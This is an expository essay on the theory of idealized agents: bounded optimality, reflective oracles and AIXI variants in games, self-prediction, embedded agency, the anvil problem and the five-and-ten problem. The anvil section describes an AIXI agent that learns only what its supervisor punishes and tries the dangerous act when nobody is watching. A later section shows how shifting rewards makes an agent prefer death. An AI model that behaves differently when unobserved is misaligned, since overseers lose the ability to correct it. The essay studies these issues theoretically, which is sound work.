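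Under this standard, a machine can handle an unknown deadline in a simple way. It runs a program designed to finish in 1 second, then one designed for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, doubling each time, and keeps the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after 14 seconds, it has finished the four-second program and is still running the eight-second one. A machine four times as fast would have finished a program that needs 16 seconds on the original machine. Speeding up the machine by a constant factor of four is always enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

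### Does this hand the problem back to the designer?

Bounded optimality requires a designer to use the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it, and the designer's time is limited too. This objection is correct, but it applies to specifications in general. The rules of chess don't include a good chess program, and AIXI doesn't include a practical method, so the designer has to find one.

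AIXI's equation describes how the agent should form its beliefs and compare its actions, whereas bounded optimality doesn't specify how the program should work internally. The best program might use Bayes's rule, a table of answers or a few crude habits. If the environments are simple enough to simulate, a designer with a much larger computer could in principle test every program that fits the machine. AIXItl, as the agent, performs this search itself, but a designer can do it once, before the deadlines begin, and can use mathematics to rule out most of the programs.

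Bounded optimality is therefore most useful where theorists can prove something about the best program, as they can when the deadline is unknown. It also correctly treats thinking as an action that takes time, which neither AIXI nor logical induction does. Like AIXI, it depends on a choice of machine, but with better reason, because M is the computer that will run the program. AIXI's reference machine is an arbitrary choice of language for measuring simplicity.

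The designer's other choice is E, the collection of environments. If every safe in E has a short number, the best program will always search until it finds the factors, and it will lose 10 on every long number it is given later. Making the program adaptable helps only if E contains situations that reward adaptability. A designer could include all computable environments and weight them with the universal prior. Since only finitely many programs fit on a finite machine, one of them would have the highest average score, but no general method could calculate the scores exactly.

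### Is scarcity part of what intelligence means?

Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Pei Wang has defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, the system must work with a fixed processing capacity, handle tasks that can arrive at any moment with their own time limits, and accept tasks and information that its designer did not foresee.

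AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is not intelligent by Wang's definition because it never lacks resources. Neither is a program that sorts lists with a fixed method and always has enough time to finish. Wang regards this as ordinary computation, however useful. Opening the safe by looking up the factors in a complete table would not require intelligence, but deciding which approach to try before the offer ends would.

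Pei Wang's system, NARS, records how much evidence it has for each belief instead of spreading probabilities over a complete list of hypotheses. If three of four observed cases support a statement, its frequency is 3/4. With the usual setting, its confidence after n cases is n/(n + 1), which is 4/5 here. If 300 of 400 cases supported the statement, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be above 99%, so one new case would change the belief much less. NARS divides its limited time among tasks according to their priority, and can improve an answer later if it has time to return to it.

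One objection to Wang's definition is that a system given enough memory and speed to handle all its tasks with time to spare would no longer count as intelligent, even though it would do better at everything. Wang can reply that this never happens in an open world, where there is always a harder task. This is plausible for a scientist or a robot, but it makes the definition depend on a system's circumstances as well as its abilities. Legg and Hutter's example of a rat with human-level abilities raises the opposite difficulty, since most people would judge the rat by what it can do and not by how little brain it needs.

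A more serious limitation is that Wang's definition specifies the conditions a system must work under but gives no score for comparing how well two systems adapt, so it cannot replace the measure Wang criticizes. Bounded optimality provides a score, but only after a designer has described the environments and their probabilities. That step is doubtful if a system must face unforeseen tasks, as Wang requires, because a designer cannot list those tasks in advance.

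## Can an ideal agent reason about itself and its equals?

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but they exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's actions. When two AIXIs play a game, the regret bound still limits how much worse each agent's predictions can be than those of the best program. However, even the best program may be a poor model of the opponent, and no theorem shows that either agent will play well.

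A time limit doesn't remove the problem. Soares describes a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps between observations. If there are a million such programs and t is 1,000, the predictor may need a billion steps per turn to run them all. A program that simulates the predictor's world step by step has to carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit of 1,000. Raising t to a billion doesn't help, because the predictor may then need 10^15 steps. In Soares's words, the predictor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limited computing time, has the same fault.

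The fault may be harmless if the predictor's observations don't depend on its own calculations. A camera on the roof records the same clouds whatever the predictor computes, and a quick program may predict them well. The fault matters when the observations do depend on those calculations, for example when an equally powerful opponent is trying to guess the predictor's next move.

### Two players who simulate each other

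In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. The first player could run the second's program to see what it will choose. But if the second does the same, its program starts by running the first's, which starts by running the second's, and neither player ever makes a move.

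A better prediction method would not help, because the programs are deterministic and each must make a definite choice. If the first chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails. But if the first predicts that, it will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Every other pair of choices leads to a similar contradiction. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because a player with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent that also has one.

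Game theory resolves this by letting the players randomize. If both choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. However, the players must be listed before the analysis starts. AIXI has no such list, since its opponent is just part of whatever produces its percepts. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted a theory in which players are no more special than "rocks or clouds".

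### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that learning can lead players to an equilibrium. Suppose several players repeat a known game forever. Each has a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If each prior gives some positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

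The condition is hard to meet because the other players also best-respond to their beliefs. If a player's prior covers some class of strategies, the best responses to such priors must belong to that class too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines the grain of truth problem as finding a reasonably large class with this property.

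Small classes that contain the players' best responses are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider a repeated version in which every strategy cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. After the first defection, each player expects the other to keep defecting, so the best response is to defect forever. Before that, a player only has to decide when to start defecting, if at all. The best response is therefore in the class, whatever the prior.

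Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Suppose a player multiplies the payoff by 0.6 for each round of delay and is almost certain that its opponent plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating forever is worth 7.5 and defecting forever 6.5, while alternating, starting with a defection, is worth about 7.8. Alternating is the best response, but it is not in the class.

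The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give each strategy a positive weight. The computable strategies can all have positive weights, but a best response to a universal mixture of them need not be computable, so it can fall outside the class. AIXI has the same problem. For two decades, most results were proofs that various desirable properties could not be combined. According to Wyeth and his co-authors, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that meets both requirements.

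### An oracle that can answer at random

The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M prints 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle while it runs. If M always prints either 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
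- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. Any constant answer would be wrong, because the program would never print 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always print 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows random answers in that case. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program printed 1 exactly 30% of the time.

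It is less obvious that one oracle can answer every question consistently, since countless programs may query it about one another. Fallenstein and her co-authors use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one can. Their proof considers a table that gives the probability of a yes to each question. The table determines how often each program prints 1, and the three rules then determine which answers the table should contain. A reflective oracle is a table that already contains those answers.

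For the contrary program, the only relevant entry in the table is q, the probability of a yes. The program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the corrected entry is 1, and if q is above 1/2, it is 0. At q = 1/2, the third rule allows every value from 0 to 1, including 1/2, so the corrected entry can equal q. Without this range of values, the corrected entry would jump from 1 to 0 and might never equal q. The fixed-point theorem extends this argument to infinitely many entries at once.

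### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

where both values lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. The agent only gives the oracle a description of the program and never runs it, so the players don't get stuck simulating each other.

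In matching pennies, let h be the probability that the second player chooses heads. For the first player, heads wins with probability h and tails with probability 1 − h, so the formula gives (h − (1 − h) + 1)/2 = h. The first player therefore asks the oracle whether the second chooses heads more than half the time. If h were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, and h would be 0. If h were less than 1/2, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads, and h would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so h must be exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, the first player also chooses heads with probability 1/2. Both players choose at random because the oracle answers them at random.

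Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of such a game results from some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play. Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. With some oracles they always keep left, and with others they always keep right. Neither agent has to work out which side the other will choose, because the oracle they share determines it.

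### An AIXI among its equals

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a procedure that approximates one in stages. At stage k, it fills in a table for the first k questions, using only multiples of 2^−k as probabilities. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their output contradicts the table. If there is no contradiction, it refines the table and adds another question. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries a different table. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and at least one can be refined forever because a reflective oracle exists. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable, meaning that the search eventually settles on an answer to each question, though nobody can tell when it has done so.

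A program can't use such an oracle to solve the halting problem, because the oracle's definition leaves some of its answers open. Suppose program A runs program B and prints 1 if B halts. If B halts, the oracle must answer yes when asked whether A prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. If B runs forever, A prints nothing, and the oracle may still answer yes, so a yes doesn't prove that B halts. The oracle also reassigns the probability that a program prints nothing to the outputs 0 or 1, which removes the missing probability that complicates Solomonoff's mixture.

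In reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor proposed in 2015, each hypothesis is an environment program with access to a reflective oracle. A program with the same oracle can compute a mixture of all these environments and choose the best action, even when two actions are exactly tied. The agent therefore needs no more computational power than the environments it considers, and some of those environments contain other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They add that a limit-computable oracle gives reflective AIXI an anytime algorithm, a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI without allowing small errors.

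But a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first has a dogmatic prior that makes it repeat heads, heads, tails, because it expects to get nothing forever if it does anything else. The second has a similar prior that makes it always choose heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although it could win every round by always choosing heads. The second could also win every round by choosing the opposite of each of the first agent's moves. Both agents learn to predict their rewards correctly, and neither ever changes its behaviour.

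If the agents know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem rules out this outcome. The 2016 paper said this followed immediately from its construction. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, say the earlier work did not fully state or prove the result, and they supply the proof. They also show that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

If the agents don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, which keeps them exploring. For any margin ε, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response then approaches 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that other players exist. But the result covers only situations that the agents reach, so they may respond badly to moves that nobody makes.

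The agents may also learn to play an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### How much work does the shared oracle do?

A Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless two actions seem exactly equally good, so it is strange that Bayesian agents should learn to randomize in matching pennies. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to argue that such learning is usually impossible. Adding a tiny random amount to each payoff makes the probability of an exact tie zero. The agents then stop randomizing, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their correct predictions.

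Wyeth and his co-authors reply that their theorem covers only a countable class of games and strategies, which excludes payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. A random real number almost certainly has no program that prints its digits. Within the countable class, the oracle can create an exact tie by how it fills in the missing output of programs that never halt. This answers the mathematical objection, but the solution depends heavily on the oracle, which has to keep each agent exactly indifferent between its options.

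The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and his co-authors find this assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. If an agent whose oracle makes everyone keep to their own left meets one whose oracle makes everyone keep to their own right, the two will block each other in the corridor. Each would be right about the other if they shared its oracle, but the theorem does not guarantee that either has a hypothesis that describes the other.

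### Predicting one's own next move

An agent that can represent its equals can also represent itself. AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts what it will do instead. It has a mixture ξ of environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture ζ of policies that might describe its own behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the policies gain or lose weight according to how accurately they predict the agent's actions. At each step the agent chooses

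a_t = argmax_a V_ξ^ζ(history, a),

where V is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 for staying outside a room. Entering gives no immediate reward but lets the agent choose between rewards of 1 and 0. AIXI assumes that it will choose the 1, so it enters. If Self-AIXI assigns equal probability to the two choices, its expected reward for entering is only 0.5, so it stays outside. It would choose the 1 if it entered, because that would then be the better action, but its self-model doesn't predict this. If it has often chosen the larger reward elsewhere, its self-model might assign a 90% probability to choosing the 1, and it would enter.

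This method uses a prediction instead of searching through every possible future plan, much as a practical system can learn from its past searches and then search less. Wyeth and his co-authors suggest that it also resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing exactly how they will act later.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and his co-authors constructed one using a reflective oracle, but they left unresolved another assumption, about the agent's behaviour in situations it doesn't reach. Nobody has shown that any choice of policies and environments satisfies this second assumption.

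*A Model-Free Universal AI* suggests avoiding these assumptions by having the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. An agent that stays outside the room because it doubts its own future choice would then occasionally enter, choose the 1 most of the time, and correct its self-model. The paper says that with this change, its proof that another agent becomes nearly optimal also works for Self-AIXI with few alterations. But the agent keeps experimenting, including with actions that may do permanent harm.

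### Treating actions like percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. A more direct way to put an agent in its own world is to use one Solomonoff distribution over the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They note that people had usually assumed this approach would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

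Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two equally likely programs. In one, the agent presses the left button and a lamp in another building is on. In the other, the agent presses the right button and the lamp is off. Pressing a button has no effect on the lamp. In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs to the programs and don't change their weights. But when joint AIXI considers pressing left, it discards the program that predicted it would press right, and becomes certain that the lamp is on. If a lit lamp means a reward, it presses left.

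The convergence theorem doesn't apply to joint AIXI, because the agent chooses actions by maximizing reward instead of drawing them from its own distribution. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the agent could learn in the worst case, if an adversary chose its actions. They consider a simple environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept that follows copies it.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even the copying environment. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some endless sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct next percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks to zero. AIXI's usual mixture cannot fail this way because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts therefore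 never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight. The action sequence that defeats joint AIXI can't be computable, because otherwise Solomonoff's theorem would apply to the actions and percepts together.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one removes this failure. In any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the rescaled probability of the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever the actions. This means the missing probability belonged to programs that print nothing further. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct percept and 0.001 to the wrong one, the remaining 0.399 belongs to those programs, and rescaling raises 0.6 to about 0.998. Solomonoff argued for rescaling because it improved a bound, but here it determines whether the predictor learns.

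The positive result gives no rate of learning. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments with random percepts, but the question is open. They also describe another joint mixture, which weights each program only by how well it has predicted percepts, not actions. This mixture dominates AIXI's usual one, so it cannot fail on the copying environment in the same way.

We don't know how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. It might never produce the sequence of actions that defeats it, in which case the negative result would be irrelevant. But even if it learned to predict percepts under every sequence of actions, that wouldn't show that it chooses good ones.

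### Cooperating with a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has the agent predict actions and percepts together, but uses reflective oracles to give the agent a grain of truth. Each hypothesis describes a universe that contains the agent and everything around it, including other agents. This lets the agent use what it knows about itself to predict similar agents. Two AI systems might be similar because they started from the same base model or separately arrived at similar solutions to the same task.

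The paper claims that such agents can cooperate where classical ones cannot. Its main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents play against each other. The classical argument is that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the twin does. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if its twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its twin defects. So both defect and get 1. An agent that expects its twin to make the same choice compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

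The agents need not be identical. If s is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7 (about 71%). Earlier proposals for this kind of cooperation often let agents read each other's source code or gave them a similarity score, whereas these agents infer the similarity from what they observe.

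This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting against a twin. The paper argues that the evidential approach is rational for an agent that is part of its world. But the same reasoning seems much less sensible in the lamp example, because pressing left brings good news without making anything better. A defender could answer that a better model of the lamp would remove the correlation, while no better model would make a twin's choice independent of one's own.

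The convergence theorem also guarantees less than the example suggests. It shows only that the agents eventually come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are connected to others' actions. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Suppose two twins play repeatedly, and each believes the other will defect regardless of its own choice. Both defect, both see what they predicted, and neither learns what would have happened if it had cooperated. The universal prior does make an agent see some connection between its own policy and the rest of the world, but a weak connection is not enough when cooperation is the better choice only if the agent thinks its twin is more than 71% likely to act as it does.

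### The limit that remains

All these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A real agent that designs a faster successor must decide how much to trust calculations it cannot check. Reflective AIXI never faces this decision, because a faster computer would not help it.

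A reflective oracle also does not make Soares's predictor work on a real machine. The predictor excluded its own world because that world needed more than t steps per turn. It could include that world if it were allowed to consult the oracle in a single step, but a real machine has to compute the oracle's answer. The known procedure searches through tables of answers and may revise any answer later. Two agents that stop the search at different times may therefore use different tables and lose the agreement that allowed them to predict each other.

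## What changes when the agent is part of its world?

Reflective AIXI can reason about agents as powerful as itself, but nothing in its world can damage it. A real robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on, so the robot could destroy it with its own arm.

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can keep every possible game in his head. Like AIXI, he is a dualistic agent. Emmy is an embedded agent because she is part of the world she acts on. She differs from Alexei in four ways.

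Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. If she is a robot, her motors warm the room, her body casts a shadow, and a technician can change her memory without her camera detecting anything. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. This is a problem for Bayes's rule, which works by eliminating false hypotheses from a list, because none of the hypotheses on Emmy's list is true.

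Emmy can reason about and change herself. If she designs a better planning program, she has to judge whether it will still pursue her goals, although it may be too clever for her to check. Finally, she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and they can wear out or work against each other. If she sets up a subprogram to make money for some larger purpose, it may propose plans that make money but ruin that purpose. These features overlap. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear what counts as her output.

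### The anvil

The best-known illustration of what dualism might cost an agent is a robot that runs AIXI and drops an anvil on its own computer. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, defends the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that reads actions and returns percepts, and Hutter's equation counts only lives in which this exchange continues to the last cycle.
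2. The equation chooses every future action by the same rule. No hypothesis fully describes a machine carrying out that rule, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.
3. AIXI therefore cannot consider the possibility that the anvil will end or alter its own calculation. It assumes that it will go on observing and choosing after the blow.
4. An agent that assumes this has no reason to protect its computer, and may smash it to see what happens.

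The last step does not follow. AIXI could expect to go on observing nothing but darkness and a reward of 0, which would be reason enough to leave the anvil alone. AIXI specialists made the same point in reply to this line of criticism. They see no real difference between the end of all percepts and an endless series of identical ones, which AIXI can represent. An agent that has never seen what anvils do may still make a fatal mistake, as a child may. One commenter on Bensinger's post says that his own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without parental supervision.

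The specialists suggest raising AIXI in a similar way, with a supervisor who lowers its reward a little whenever it lifts something heavy above its computer, until it learns to stop. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what the supervisor punishes rather than what is dangerous, so it would have no protection from dangers the supervisor had not thought of. It might also notice that punishments come only when the supervisor's hand is near the button, and try the anvil when nobody is there. Mild punishments near the edge of a cliff might not deter it either, if it gave enough weight to the hypothesis that a large reward lay at the bottom.

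He also doubts that AIXI would come to expect endless darkness on its own. Its past percepts have been varied, and every dark period has ended. A program that reproduces this history and then outputs zeros forever needs an extra instruction, so it should be longer than one that continues the earlier pattern. If the difference is 12 bits, the prior favours the shorter program by about 4,000 to 1, and no observation before the blow can change these odds.

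This central disagreement depends on what the shortest successful programs look like. Suppose the best predictor of the robot's camera is a simulation of the room, including the camera and its cable. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, ordinary physics stops the signal, so the program that shows the room as before now needs the extra instruction. The commenter with the children makes this argument. Another commenter replies that every hypothesis has to treat the robot's computer as special anyway, because it must specify which events in the room become percepts. Both arguments seem right. A physical simulation predicts that the camera will break, but the program must still output something after the cable is cut, and the agent has no data on what that should be.

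The commenter who wrote that reply also suggests that AIXI could get some data if it ran on several machines in different places and shared information among them. Whenever one machine was destroyed, the agent would no longer be able to see or act there. It could learn from a few such losses and apply what it learned to the remaining machines. Cole Wyeth, also commenting on the post, reports that Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because a robot will see its own body through its camera and model most of its hardware.

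AIXI can represent some kinds of brain damage. If a blow swaps two wires, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one, the result is another computable environment. AIXI's prior also includes programs in which the robot ignores AIXI's commands after the blow and follows some other program. AIXI would interpret this as losing control of the robot, which it would still have a reason to avoid. Bensinger concedes in the discussion that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death. The anvil argument shows that AIXI's caution depends on its prior and training, but it doesn't show that AIXI would drop the anvil.

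### Death as missing probability

Premise 1 also leaves out the programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts. Because of these programs, the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes that the shortfall is AIXI's estimate of the probability of its own death.

On this reading, if AIXI gives a total probability of 0.97 to all the percepts that might follow an action, it assigns a 3% chance to the action killing it. The paper makes the specialists' point precise by proving that a value-maximizing agent treats the end of its percepts exactly as it would treat a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

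The equivalence also means that shifting every reward by a constant can change whether the agent tries to survive. For an agent that lives forever, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. But death always counts as 0, so the shift makes living worse relative to dying. An agent that earns 0.4 per step prefers to live. If the designer subtracts 1, so that the same life earns −0.6 per step, the agent prefers to die as soon as possible.

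The paper also shows that as AIXI goes on living, its estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, whatever the true risk is. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that its life is safe and that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. Under the second, the probability of surviving fifty steps is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An agent that survives them therefore favours the first by almost 200 to 1, and puts its risk of dying at the next step at about one in 2,000. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent has merely been lucky. Its reasoning is correct Bayesian reasoning, and most agents in such a world would die before becoming so confident, but it means that experience can only lower AIXI's estimate of the risk on its current path.

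AIXI may keep a high estimate of the risk of actions it has never taken. An agent near a cliff needs this caution, but the same mechanism makes an agent with a dogmatic prior avoid a harmless door forever. The agent can't tell the two cases apart without trying the action. Its initial estimates come from the share of programs on the reference machine that get stuck, which has no obvious connection to cliffs or anvils.

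The proposal therefore lets AIXI represent death without new hypotheses. But it covers only the end of the agent's interaction with the world, and an embedded agent's calculations can also affect the world while they are running.

### A prize that depends on the heat of thinking

Soares gives an example he calls the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, worth 1. Action X breaks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This usually requires a huge amount of trial and error. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gives off too much heat.

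Two agents could both end up performing X, one by searching through a trillion possible inputs and the other because its designer happened to build in the right one. The game gives the first agent 0 and the second 10. But an environment in the Legg–Hutter measure receives only an agent's actions, so it must give these two agents the same reward, since they act identically. The game is therefore not included in the measure, even though the measure covers every computable environment with suitable rewards.

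Adding channels to the interface would cover only the side effects that somebody has thought of, such as heat, power consumption or fan noise. If the agent reported its temperature as part of its action, it could report any number it liked, whereas real heat is a by-product that the agent may not even know about. If the environment received the true temperature instead, the specification would have to say which hardware the agent runs on, as bounded optimality already does to account for computing time.

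It is also unclear what an agent "could have done" in this game. Soares points out that whether a clever agent could compute X without ever getting too hot depends on its hardware. AIXI has no hardware, so the question of how well it would play has no answer. AIXItl could run on a physical machine, but it runs its whole collection of programs before every move, so it could not choose to compute less even if it learned that heat destroys the prizes.

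A second game requires an agent to change its own program. A robot controlled by AIXItl carries cargo worth $1, and a trader offers to exchange it for cargo worth $100. The trader fears being cheated but cannot simulate anything as large as AIXItl, so it inspects only the first eight registers of the robot's memory. It trades only if they hold a short program that will obviously drop the robot's cargo on the next turn and then wait.

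A simple hand-written program can win by putting these instructions in place, making the trade and then loading any program to run next. AIXItl never wins, no matter how often it plays, because it controls only the register that holds its output, and the other registers have to keep running AIXItl. The trader would deal with any robot that could rearrange its memory as required, and has no special rule against AIXItl.

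One could connect AIXItl's output to the memory that holds its program. Its first output would then replace it with a different program, and none of the theorems about AIXItl would apply to the replacement. AIXItl starts with no information about self-modification, so the new program would most likely be useless. A more careful design would run AIXItl in a protected layer and restore it from a backup whenever one of its programs finished. This design might well win the game. But the designer, not AIXItl, would have solved the problem of surviving self-modification, and the backup would be another physical object that could be destroyed.

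### Why an agent might take five dollars instead of ten

Self-knowledge causes trouble even when nothing threatens the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. AIXI would have no difficulty, because each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the action as input. It can input "take the $5", then "take the $10", and compare the results. An embedded agent's world has no such input, because the agent's decision is a fact about the world like any other, and only one decision will occur.

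The obvious approach is to compare the expected amount of money given each action. But the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the $10 is

P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10).

If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, this means dividing by zero.

Logic seems to offer an alternative, because an agent can prove what follows from an action without giving the action a probability. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whichever amount it takes. The agent knows its own program and the program of its very simple universe, and it spends a long time searching for proofs. If it proves that taking the $5 yields some amount x, taking the $10 yields some amount y, and x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though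 the $10 would pay more.

The reason is that in logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" is false.
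3. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. The agent can prove this too, since it knows its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that any system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can prove S itself.
5. So there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains an error. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking will not correct the mistake, because the agent finds the proof by thinking longer.

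The example is slightly unfair because the agent treats the two notes differently. An agent without this bias would look for any proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would take the $10 here, because the non-spurious proofs are very short in such a simple universe. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they get hardly any longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the agent may find a spurious proof first.

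Real agents are never completely certain what they will do, but *Embedded Agency* argues that this uncertainty often doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the path on the left, and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can calculate, without dividing by zero, what to expect if it goes right. But it will expect to be damaged in that case, so going right looks terrible even if the path on the right is better.

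Another remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then. If it does so in 1% of a thousand rounds, it will take the $10 by chance about five times and see what it gets. The agent then learns realistic expectations if similar choices recur, but this helps little with a decision that arises only once. A random action could also destroy the agent, for example by dropping an anvil on it, before it learns to avoid the danger.

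### Three open questions

Soares uses the name "naturalized induction" for the problem of predicting a universe that contains and computes the predictor. A specification comparable to Solomonoff's would have to define which environments to include, how to score the predictor in each, and how to weight them. He considers all three questions open.

Solomonoff could allow all Turing machines as environments because his predictor is outside them. An embedded predictor is part of its environment, and most Turing machines do not contain any given predictor, so it would be strange to test it on all of them. Ideally, the set would include only the machines that embed the predictor, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of embedding. With a loose enough code for translating physical states into symbols, one could claim to find any algorithm in the vibrations of a rock. The set must also contain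 the real universe, whatever its physics turns out to be.

Scoring is also difficult because an embedded predictor can change what it has to predict. A robot that smashes its camera will predict every later frame correctly and get an excellent log loss, although it has learned nothing about the world. Soares asks whether a predictor should earn credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings more predictable. The boundary between the predictor and its environment may also move during the test. Simpler universes should presumably get more weight, but measuring simplicity requires a language for describing possible universes, which depends on the answer to the first question.

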